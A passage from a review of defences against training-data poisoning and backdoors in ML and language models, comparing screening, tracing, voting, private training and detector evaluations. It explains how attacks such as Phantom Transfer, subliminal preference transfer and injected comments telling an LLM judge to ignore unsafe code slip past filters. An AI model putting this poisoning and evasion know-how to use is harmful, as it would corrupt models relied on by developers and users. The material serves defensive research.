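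If an attacker plants the same poisoned text 250 times, duplicate removal leaves only one copy, which is probably not enough to create a backdoor. But the attacker can vary the text. The gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' study ended in random tokens, so no two would have been identical.

A perplexity filter removes the texts that an existing language model predicts least well, so it should easily catch that gibberish. It would have done worse on the BenchDoor poison, which usually had lower perplexity than the clean text.

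Text-anomaly detectors learn what typical examples look like and flag those that differ. A developer can also ask a language model to rate each example against written criteria. Both methods have little to detect when the trigger isn't a piece of text, as in a 2026 backdoor that responds to length.

All these methods have a practical advantage over the detectors in earlier sections because they don't require a training run on the suspicious data. A developer can use them before paying for training, and the results don't depend on how much of the poison a model has learned.

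### A test on crowdsourced conversations

Companies often fine-tune chatbots on conversations that users contribute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied an attacker who contributes to such a dataset to steal the rest of it. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a real question on that topic. The model learns to recite questions on request, including other users' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that one 14-billion-parameter model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

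The poisoned examples are hard to filter out because they contain no strange trigger, wrong answer or harmful content. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of them with 5,040 benign examples from a mathematics dataset and tried three text-anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK. They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together, flagging the most unusual 2% each time. They also asked a language-model judge to rate each example on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy.

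| Method | F1, instructions only | F1, responses only | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten configurations found no poison, although the paper describes this as "most". Flagging a random 2% of the examples would give an F1 score of about 0.02, so only CVDD did clearly better than chance. At its best, it found 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. CVDD did best on the responses, possibly because the poisoned responses were questions rather than answers. The judge found 4% of the poison, and its published scores imply that it flagged a similar share of the benign examples.

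On the instructions, DATE found 40% of the poison, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. It flagged about 100 instructions, so it found two of the five poisoned ones. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors, so the 100 poisoned examples apparently contained only about five different requests. A developer who counted repeated instructions before deleting the duplicates might have noticed these requests, so a simple check can sometimes catch poison that a sophisticated detector misses. An attacker could avoid this check by rewording the requests.

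### Harmful influence in harmless-looking data

A judge can flag only problems that appear in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions the preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out every continuation that contained anything but numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to mention cats.

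*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a theorem of Cloud and colleagues. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The numbers don't need to encode anything about cats in a form a reader could recognise.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The preference transferred best when this addition was of intermediate size, and it didn't transfer at all when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when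 the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

Ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model to another too. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) trained a student model on paraphrases written by a biased teacher. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Filtering by content would therefore not have helped. The paper suggests tracking where the data came from and testing the model that generated it. Filtering by influence scores doesn't reliably remove the responsible examples either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

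In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into an attack that works even when the teacher and student are different models. They told a teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language-model judge detected any positive sentiment towards it. The remaining answers look innocuous. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

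They fine-tuned several models on this data, then tried to stop the attack with 11 defences, including a control that deleted 10% of the data at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for its favourite leader, religion or the like. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
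| Deleting a random 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Even the judge that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. But the filters did work on an ordinary backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick", where a basic judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both found all the poison, with false-positive rates of 6% and 0% respectively.

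Paraphrasing cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. Paraphrasing may have removed some of the teacher's wording but kept enough for the attack to work. They suggest that models learn shared associations between writing styles and particular subjects, which would explain how a preference passes between unrelated models.

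These results are weaker evidence about detectors that use internal signals. Draganov and colleagues ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE on embeddings from a separate sentence model, not on the activations of the model they were training. And every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

This attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas in the experiments of Souly and colleagues it depended on their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. An attacker therefore needs to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data, and a developer is much more likely to notice a supplier that large than someone who adds 250 documents. Checking where the data came from is probably most useful against this kind of attack, which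 content filters are worst at catching.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

Screening has to anticipate every kind of poison, but once a deployed model has misbehaved, the developer has something specific to look for. Gao and colleagues' CodeTracer starts from one piece of unsafe code that a model wrote and searches the fine-tuning data for the files that led the model to write it. It doesn't need the model's gradients or activations.

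First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour and picks out the dangerous snippet. A second model converts this snippet and every function in the training data into lists of numbers that represent what the code does, and selects the 500 files with the closest match. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each file against the description to decide whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

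Gao and colleagues planted 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 when the attack needed seven variants of each file. The poison taught a code-completion model to make one of three mistakes, such as switching off the security check on a web connection. Across eight attacks, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But because poison was so rare, more than half of the flagged files were clean in every test with 20 poisoned files. After Gao and colleagues deleted the flagged files and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 89% before. Each trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

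The paper also compares CodeTracer with methods that search the training data without a known bad output. One is CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses. Two others cluster the code using a model's internal representations of it. The table shows the share of poisoned files that each method found for four ways of writing the unsafe code.

| Method | Unsafe code in plain view | Hidden in comments | Library under a false name | Library name assembled when the code runs |
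|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 47% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 23% | 17% | 15% | 36% |
| K-means clustering | 27% | 33% | 17% | 18% |
| Spectral clustering | 9% | 17% | 12% | 45% |
| CodeTracer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

CodeTracer had a large advantage because it had information about what to look for. Among the other methods, neither reading the code nor examining the representations was consistently better. CodeQL did best when the unsafe code was undisguised, which fits Improta's finding that a similar scanner beat activation-based detectors on such code. CodeQL found nothing when the attacker hid the code in comments or assembled the library's name at run time. The comparison covers only missed poison, so a method could look better in the table simply because it flagged more files.

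Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a doubt about the low false-positive rate. The three unsafe patterns are common in legitimate code, so the rate means little unless the clean files contained enough examples of them. Some of the false alarms may also be files where an honest programmer made the same mistake. Deleting those files would do little harm, but accusing the programmers who wrote them of an attack would be harmful.

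CodeTracer also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. The share of poisoned functions it missed was 1% for most attacks on the same task, rising to 5% when attackers padded the functions with irrelevant code and 2% when they added comments telling the judge to ignore the unsafe lines. Its main limitation is that it works only after someone notices and honestly reports a bad output. An attacker could fabricate a report to get legitimate files deleted, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports.

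### Voting between separate models

A developer can also limit the effect of poison that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training set into many parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every input.

A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the formula uses the sum of the pixel values. An attacker who inserts a photograph changes only one part, so the photograph can change at most one vote.

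Suppose 50 models classify a photograph of a cat. Thirty-two vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and six vote for other classes, so "cat" leads by 20 votes. Each poisoned example can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After nine such changes, "cat" still wins by 23 to 21, but a tenth ties the vote at 22.

Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed numbered list. If "cat" comes before "dog", it wins the tie, and the answer is safe against ten insertions. Otherwise it is safe against nine. In general,

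safe number of changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up comes first in the list and 0 if the winner does. (With several rivals, the developer uses the one that gives the smallest result.) Deleting an example also counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version, so the lead of 20 protects against only five altered photographs, or four if "dog" comes first.

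No detector offers this guarantee, which holds for any kind of poison, dirty-label or clean-label, even if the developer never finds or recognises it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, unless the trigger would fool the models even without poisoned training data. For a patched photograph of a dog, the developer counts the models' votes with the patch in place.

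The voting defense guarantees correct answers against only a limited number of changes to the training data. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct answer against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training images on MNIST, 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Some attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images, well above the CIFAR-10 limit. A tenth poisoned image might not break the model, but the guarantee doesn't extend that far.

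Splitting the training data among more models gives each model fewer poisoned examples, but also fewer examples to learn from. With 50 models, each would train on only 1,000 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, which is probably why the guarantees for MNIST are so much larger.

If the developer can trust the images but not the labels, each model can learn from all the images but use only its own share of the labels. This version protected at least half of the test images against more than 600 false labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. It offers no such guarantee if the attacker can also add patches to the images.

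*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by training several models on each example instead of one. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Better protection would then have to come mainly from models that need less data rather than from better voting.

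Fifty separate training runs aren't feasible for the largest language models, and their open-ended text is harder to combine by voting. In 2026, Egan and colleagues described a related idea for smaller jobs. When a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry a hidden preference, using a consensus across the datasets during text generation can keep the preference out of the answers. A model trained on one of the bad datasets can still learn the preference.

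### Private training and augmentation

Differentially private training, which developers mainly use to protect personal data, also limits what any one example can do. At each training step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. One poisoned example then has only a small effect, which the noise partly hides. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure in practical versions, the guarantee is

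probability of an outcome with k extra examples ≤ e^(kε) × probability without them

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a clean training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that labels a certain dog "cat". Ten poisoned examples could raise that to at most 2.7%. With 250, the multiplier is about 72 billion, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The noise also lowers accuracy, particularly on rare but legitimate examples, because the method treats an unusual clean photograph just like a poisoned one.

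Strong augmentation is much less demanding. The developer randomly crops, flips, recolours or blends the training images. A crop may cut off the patch in the corner of the dog photograph, and blending the photograph with a picture of a ship gives it a label that is part "cat" and part "ship". Either change weakens the link between the patch and "cat". But augmentation doesn't guarantee protection, and an attacker can choose a trigger that survives it, such as a faint pattern over the whole image. Paraphrasing is the equivalent for text, and its mixed results against Phantom Transfer show that an attack can survive it too.

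### Training that pulls the poison apart

Anti-Backdoor Learning changes the loss function to widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples, then ranks the examples. Two methods from 2023 also widen this gap, but they use trusted data to control which group has the higher loss.

Confusion Training mixes the suspicious data with trusted photographs that carry random labels. A trusted photograph of a cat might be labeled "ship" in one round and "frog" in another, which keeps the network from learning to associate whiskers with "cat". The network can still learn to associate the patch with "cat", because the random labels don't contradict that link. The examples whose labels it still fits are therefore the ones suspected of being poisoned.

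In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that the results of Confusion Training (CT) vary with the poisoning rate and depend heavily on the balance between the suspect data and the randomly labelled trusted data. CT also requires at least 2,000 trusted images with labels. It does worst when a clean-label trigger resembles the normal features of its class, because the random labels then disrupt the trigger as well as those features. Narcissus is an attack of this kind, which would explain why CT missed most of the Narcissus poison in the Telltale comparison.

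ASSET, Pan and colleagues' own method, trains a model to lower a loss on a small trusted set, which needs no labels, while raising the same loss on the whole suspicious set. The two effects roughly cancel for clean training images, because those images resemble the trusted ones. Nothing in the trusted set resembles the poisoned images, so their loss rises and stays high.

The defender therefore knows in advance which end of the ranking to check, unlike with an ordinary loss filter. When poison is rare, however, the second goal acts almost entirely on clean images, so it raises their loss too. To avoid this, ASSET first runs a smaller version of the procedure to pick out the most suspicious images, then raises the loss only on those.

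Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 settings and report that only ASSET was reliable in all of them. The other detectors did especially badly on unlabelled training data, where none found more than 26% of the poison on average. The later Telltale comparison was less favourable to ASSET, especially on clean data, where it raised many false alarms, apparently because it can force data into two groups even when there is only one.

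### Training against hidden preferences

Work on subliminal learning has produced training defences for data in which no example looks suspicious. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a modified form of fine-tuning, called liminal training, with paraphrasing the data and with freezing some of the model's layers. Student models trained on paraphrased data still acquired the hidden preference in many cases. Freezing layers only partly reduced the preference, and freezing more of them meant the model learned less of its actual task. Liminal training offered a better trade-off, suppressing the preference while keeping more of the improvement on a set of mathematics problems.

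Most earlier defences require the developer to know which preference to look for. Egan and colleagues avoid this by comparing several fine-tuning runs. They have one teacher generate datasets for different tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. A preference that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the change due to a skill such as coding should vary between datasets.

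Their method, called STIFLE, divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies between datasets. In this invented example, there are four datasets and two directions:

| Direction | Change in each run | Average | Variance | Average / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Useful skill | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The skill accounts for most of the average change, but the preference dominates after the division. The developer can exaggerate the resulting direction to see which topics start to appear in the model's output, and then remove it from the weights. Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered preferences for animals in a 7-billion-parameter model and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance.

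STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden preference, so someone has to inspect the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. An attacker who poisons only one of them would produce the kind of inconsistent change that the method filters out.

### The approaches side by side

Few experiments test all three approaches on the same poison, so most of this comparison relies on separate tests. Some methods also combine approaches. ASSET, for example, changes the training to produce an internal signal.

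| | Internal-signal detectors | Data screening | Training defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The data and a model's outputs, activations, gradients or training history; often a trusted set | The data, and records of its sources for provenance; a known bad output for CodeTracer | Control of training; a trusted set for Confusion Training and ASSET |
| Cost | From milliseconds per example for GradSentry to about 26 seconds per prompt for functional attribution, often after a full training run | No training run; $0.33 per bad output for CodeTracer | Low for augmentation; many training runs for Deep Partition Aggregation; lower accuracy for private training |
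| Poison covered | Mainly backdoors that the model handles differently from clean data | Visible oddities, known unsafe content and untrusted sources | Any kind for voting and private training, if there is little of it; mainly backdoors for Confusion Training and ASSET |
| Guarantee | Usually none; some proofs that depend on how the activations are distributed | None | A fixed number of changes per answer for voting; a limit that weakens with every poisoned example for private training; none for the rest |
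| Typical failure | The signal points the wrong way, or poison and clean data look alike to the model | Every example looks normal, or the attacker uses a trusted source | There is more poison than the guarantee allows, or the defence costs too much accuracy |

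## How far can the reported detection rates be trusted?

Most published detection rates come from the same kind of experiment. Researchers take a clean dataset such as CIFAR-10, poison some of it and train a network on the result. The detector scores every training example, and the researchers can count the hits and false alarms because they know which examples they poisoned. In the full version, they then delete the flagged examples, train a new network on the rest and measure its attack success rate (ASR) and its accuracy on clean inputs.

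Tests of repaired networks need to measure both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in small image classifiers worked on at least 96.7% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Good clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that the poison is gone. A low ASR isn't enough either, because a network that answers at random also has one. *BackdoorBench* adds a third measure, robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. If a repaired network labels a dog with a trigger patch "ship", robust accuracy counts that as an error even when the attacker wanted a different label.

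Many experiments don't retrain the model after removing the flagged data, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive. The main results for PSBD, the dropout-based detector, are true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR). On traffic signs, PSBD found 91.0% of the roughly 3,920 images poisoned by the Blend attack, which overlays a faint picture on each one. It missed about 350, which could be enough to keep the backdoor working, since some attacks on CIFAR-10 work with 50 or 100 poisoned images.

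Deleting clean data can also lower a model's accuracy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and re-ran 15 of the defences. When they applied defences to CIFAR-100 with no poison in it, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the method, and was 69.1% with spectral signatures.

### What the rates mean when poison is rare

TPR and FPR don't tell a defender how many of the flagged examples are poisoned. That share, the precision, also depends on the poisoning rate:

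precision = (rate × TPR) / (rate × TPR + (1 − rate) × FPR)

On CIFAR-10, PSBD had an average TPR of 99.4% and FPR of 13.6%. The table applies these averages to a training set of 50,000 images at three poisoning rates, assuming they are the same at each rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,970 of 5,000 | 6,120 | 45% |
| 1% | 497 of 500 | 6,732 | 7% |
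| 0.1% | About 50 of 50 | 6,793 | 0.7% |

All three rows assume the detector is equally good, but at the lowest poisoning rate a person checking the flagged images would look at more than 130 for each poisoned one. That assumption seems reasonable down to a rate of 1%. Li and colleagues, who developed PSBD, tested it against one attack at that rate on CIFAR-10, and its TPR of 98.2% and FPR of 18.4% give a precision of 5%.

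False positives are a much bigger problem for web text. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study. A detector with an FPR of 1% would flag about ten million clean documents. Even a detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents would need an FPR of one in four million for half of the documents it flagged to be poisoned.

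CIFAR-10 is too small to confirm such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean examples, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 45,000 clean images, that limit is 0.0067%, or up to 67,000 false alarms in the billion-document corpus.

Some tests use equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, which makes precision look higher than it would be if poison were rare. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% on such a test, but only 27% when 2% of the data is poisoned. Wu and colleagues used equal numbers when they tried to detect their BenchDoor poison, but they reported AUROC and TPR, which don't depend on the proportion of poisoned examples. With an FPR below 5%, the high-perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in MMLU and none in the other two tasks.

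The F1 score depends on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data, because it includes precision. GradSentry, the gradient-based detector from Zhao and colleagues, had an average F1 of 82.4% in their tests at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Given its true positive rate of 100%, this corresponds to a precision of about 70%.

GradSentry's average result is good for a low-rate test, but it covers four very different datasets. On clean data, GradSentry wrongly flagged 0.06% of FreebaseQA and 10.6% of WebQA. If those rates held with 1% of the data poisoned, about 94% of the flagged examples in FreebaseQA would actually be poisoned, compared with 9% in WebQA. A defender with a new dataset doesn't know which false-positive rate to expect.

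### Poisoning rates in the tests

Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common poisoning rates in the papers they reviewed. Only about 5% of the papers used a rate as low as 0.5%. The main PSBD and GradSentry experiments used 10%.

Poisoning a larger share of the training data can make detection look easier. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which concerns the related task of recognising backdoored models, attributes the low detection rates it reports to deliberately using little poison. The original papers on the competing methods used much more poison and reported much higher detection rates.

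The poisoning rate can even reverse a signal. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) looks for poison in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. One score it tests estimates how many independent directions an example's nearest neighbours spread out in. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones at low poisoning rates, but at 10% the AUROC was 0.0, meaning every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one. This is probably because a poisoned example's neighbours are then mostly other poisoned examples. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't tell whether high or low scores are suspicious. Someone who had tested only at 10%, a rate the paper calls unrealistic, would look for low scores and be wrong for most real attacks.

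Tests at low poisoning rates can also mislead, because the attack may not work at all. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents CleanSight, a defence that checks inputs after training. The paper's main experiments poisoned half of the data. With 1% poisoned, CleanSight still caught 97% of triggered inputs in one attack. With 0.1% poisoned, all three attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% even without the defence. An ASR of 0% with CleanSight could then have been mistaken for a success, so low-rate tests also need to report the ASR without any defence.

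Filtering can also get worse as poison becomes more common. In *BackdoorBench*, which covers poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, the ASR remaining after filtering with spectral signatures or activation clustering usually rose with the poisoning rate, because the filters missed more poisoned images. After fine-tuning on clean data, the remaining ASR rose at first and then fell sharply, because a network trained on a lot of poison fits clean images less well and changes more when it trains on them again. A result at one poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to results at another, and whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the defence.

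### Trusted sets and thresholds

PSBD sets its threshold with trusted images, which Li and colleagues took from each dataset's official test set. These images were therefore clean and came from the same source as the training images. If a real defender's trusted images were sharper or simpler than the suspicious ones, dropout might affect them differently, and the threshold would be wrong for reasons unrelated to poison.

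Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has any trusted data, but they are considering an auditor who receives a finished model. Someone who holds the training set can often build a trusted set by hand. The assumption is also easier to meet when poison is rare. PSBD uses 2,500 trusted images for CIFAR-10. If a defender picked that many at random from the suspicious data, about 250 would be poisoned if 10% of the data were poisoned, but only two or three if 0.1% were.

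PSBD's threshold is harder to adapt to rare poison. To get a false positive rate near 0.1%, a defender would have to lower the threshold from the 25th percentile of the trusted set to the 0.1th. With 2,500 trusted images, two or three of them would determine the new threshold.

GradSentry's fallback threshold of 0.7 doesn't suit every dataset. On WebQA, the ideal threshold was between 0.81 and 0.82. That may be why GradSentry discarded so much of the clean version of WebQA, which had no poisoned examples to form a second group.

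Researchers usually choose such settings by experimenting on attacks they already know. Abad and colleagues therefore ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. With most defences, the remaining attack success rate varied widely between datasets. Three defences appeared consistent, but two of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to nearly zero and the third didn't work on that dataset at all. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are. However, a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to it, so the defaults may be closer to what happens in practice.

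A method well tuned to one family of attacks can also fail on another, as the filters that Draganov and colleagues tried did on Phantom Transfer. GradSentry's perfect true positive rate is likewise limited evidence, because every attack in its tests used the same malicious phrase.

### Chance

Two runs of the same attack can differ because they poison different images. *BackdoorBench* compared several ways of choosing the images and found that the choice clearly affected the attack success rate when 1% of the data was poisoned, but had little effect at 10%. Chance therefore has the largest effect at low poisoning rates, which researchers test least often.

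Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of them, so a single run could have made one of these defences appear to work or to fail.

Each PSBD result is based on ten runs, which is better than in most studies, but Li and colleagues don't report the variances in their main comparison and say only that these were relatively small.

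### Weak baselines

A new detector looks better when the detectors it is compared with do badly, and they sometimes do badly because of how the researchers ran them. In the PSBD comparison on traffic signs, spectral signatures had a TPR of 47.6% and an FPR of 50.2% against BadNets, and exactly the same rates against five other attacks, whose triggers range from a small patch to a slight warping of the whole picture. SPECTRE's rates were also identical for all six attacks, at 52.4% and 49.7%.

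A method that responded to the differences between these attacks would be unlikely to get the same result six times. The rates imply that both methods flagged half of the dataset each time, which suggests that they were set to flag half of every class. If so, the TPR depends largely on the size of the target class, as it did on Tiny ImageNet. Both TPRs fit a class with about 3,920 poisoned images and roughly 190 clean ones, if SPECTRE flagged only poisoned images and spectral signatures flagged all the clean ones before any poisoned ones. The low rates therefore don't show that the activations contained no usable signal. An AUROC for each method within the target class would have shown whether there was one.

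The same arithmetic raises a doubt about PSBD's TPR of 83.9% against Label-Consistent on Tiny ImageNet. Label-Consistent is a clean-label attack, so it can alter only images that already belong to the target class. A Tiny ImageNet class has 500 images, or 0.5% of the dataset, but the stated poisoning rate is 10%. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit on CIFAR-100, where poisoning an entire class amounts to only 1%. The rates for spectral signatures against Label-Consistent on Tiny ImageNet are also the same as against four dirty-label attacks, which suggests that the target class gained as many images as it did in those attacks. The poison in this test probably included images from other classes with changed labels. If so, the TPR is little evidence of how well PSBD detects clean-label poison.

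Other researchers have had much better results with the older methods. This table shows part of the comparison in *RPP*, with TPR before FPR in each cell.

| Detector | BadNets | WaNet | Narcissus (clean-label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 59.6% / 8.8% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 9.3% / 26.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4% / 3.9% | 78.6% / 8.2% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
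| Confusion Training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 92.6% / 9.5% | 22.1% / 17.5% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 93.0% / 11.7% | 92.1% / 4.3% |

Li and colleagues reported a true positive rate of 38.9% and a false positive rate of 51.2% for spectral signatures against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Differences in the data, the poisoning rate and the number of images each method is allowed to flag could all contribute to the gap between the two papers' results. But someone who read only one of them would misjudge how dependable the method's published rates are.

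The ranking of the detectors also depends on the attack. Activation clustering is the best of the five against BadNets and the worst against WaNet. Only ASSET finds most of the Narcissus poison. That result deserves more confidence than most because, in the separate Telltale comparison, ASSET also caught about nine-tenths of it and Confusion Training caught very little.

### What larger comparisons found

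*RPP* and PSBD are both new methods, and their developers ran the comparisons. Benchmarks not designed to promote a new detector are more useful for judging the old ones. *BackdoorBench* provides common code for 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, on four datasets and four kinds of network. Most defences removed the basic BadNets backdoor without much loss of accuracy, but many failed to remove Blend, which is almost as old. Results were much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

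Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the papers they reviewed tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Their own experiments show that a defence's results can differ greatly between datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which screens the data before the main training run, stopped the attacks and kept the network useful, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, the network's average accuracy with Metasift was just 12.6% even when there was no poison, so anyone who had chosen a defence on that smaller dataset would have rejected it.

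The defences built on internal signals did poorly in these tests. After spectral signatures was applied on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 95% with 20% poisoned. Part of that rise occurs because the attacks get stronger with more poison. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.9% when no data was poisoned but only 17.9% when 20% was, and accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-1K.

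*TraceGuard* (2026), a more recent comparison, also overturned an earlier ranking. It reports results for four filters on 19 poisoned multimodal datasets. A method listed as Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples, apparently the detector from the 2025 CLIP paper, found only 7.4% of the poison on average, while TraceGuard found 98.4% with an FPR of 5.4%. TraceGuard is the paper's own method, so its result needs independent confirmation as much as the CLIP detector's original results did.

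### A more convincing test

The remedies are mostly simple, but they take a lot of computing. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time, and several defences still didn't finish within the experiments' ten-hour limit. Only about 5% of the papers they reviewed report how long a defence takes to run.

In a convincing evaluation, researchers would fix the detector's settings before choosing the attacks, then test progressively lower poisoning rates until the attacks fail even without a defense. They would also test the detector on a dataset with no poison. The ToxScreen benchmark is a useful example, because Hughes and colleagues trained a matching clean model for each configuration of their backdoored models. The attacks would include clean-label poison and poison with varied outputs, and some attackers would know how the detector works. About 58% of the papers in Abad and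 colleagues' review consider such an attacker.

Researchers should let each method flag the same number of examples and publish the counts alongside the rates. They should then retrain several times on the remaining data and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of examples at random, as Draganov and colleagues did. Without that control, it isn't clear whether the detector weakened the backdoor or deleting that much data at random would have done the same.

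Measuring a very low false-positive rate (FPR) requires a large test, but researchers don't have to poison a large corpus to run one. They can measure the true-positive rate (TPR) on a few hundred planted examples and the FPR on millions of clean ones. At GradSentry's speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, scoring ten million clean examples would take between two and six days on one processor. GradSentry's largest test sets have 5,000 examples, which is too few to distinguish an FPR of one in ten thousand from one in ten million.

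## Is there poison that no detector can find?

Some poison is provably undetectable. Theory can establish this because it can cover attacks nobody has tried, while even a better evaluation covers only those the researchers thought to include. If the same dataset could have arisen innocently, no test of the data or the model can reveal the attack. Cryptography can also hide a backdoor, but the known methods require more control than an attacker gets by only supplying training examples.

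### Two histories of one dataset

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The resulting pictures were unusual but plausible. Classifiers trained on them tended to label photographs of other things as "cat" when a hat appeared, so the hat worked as a trigger.

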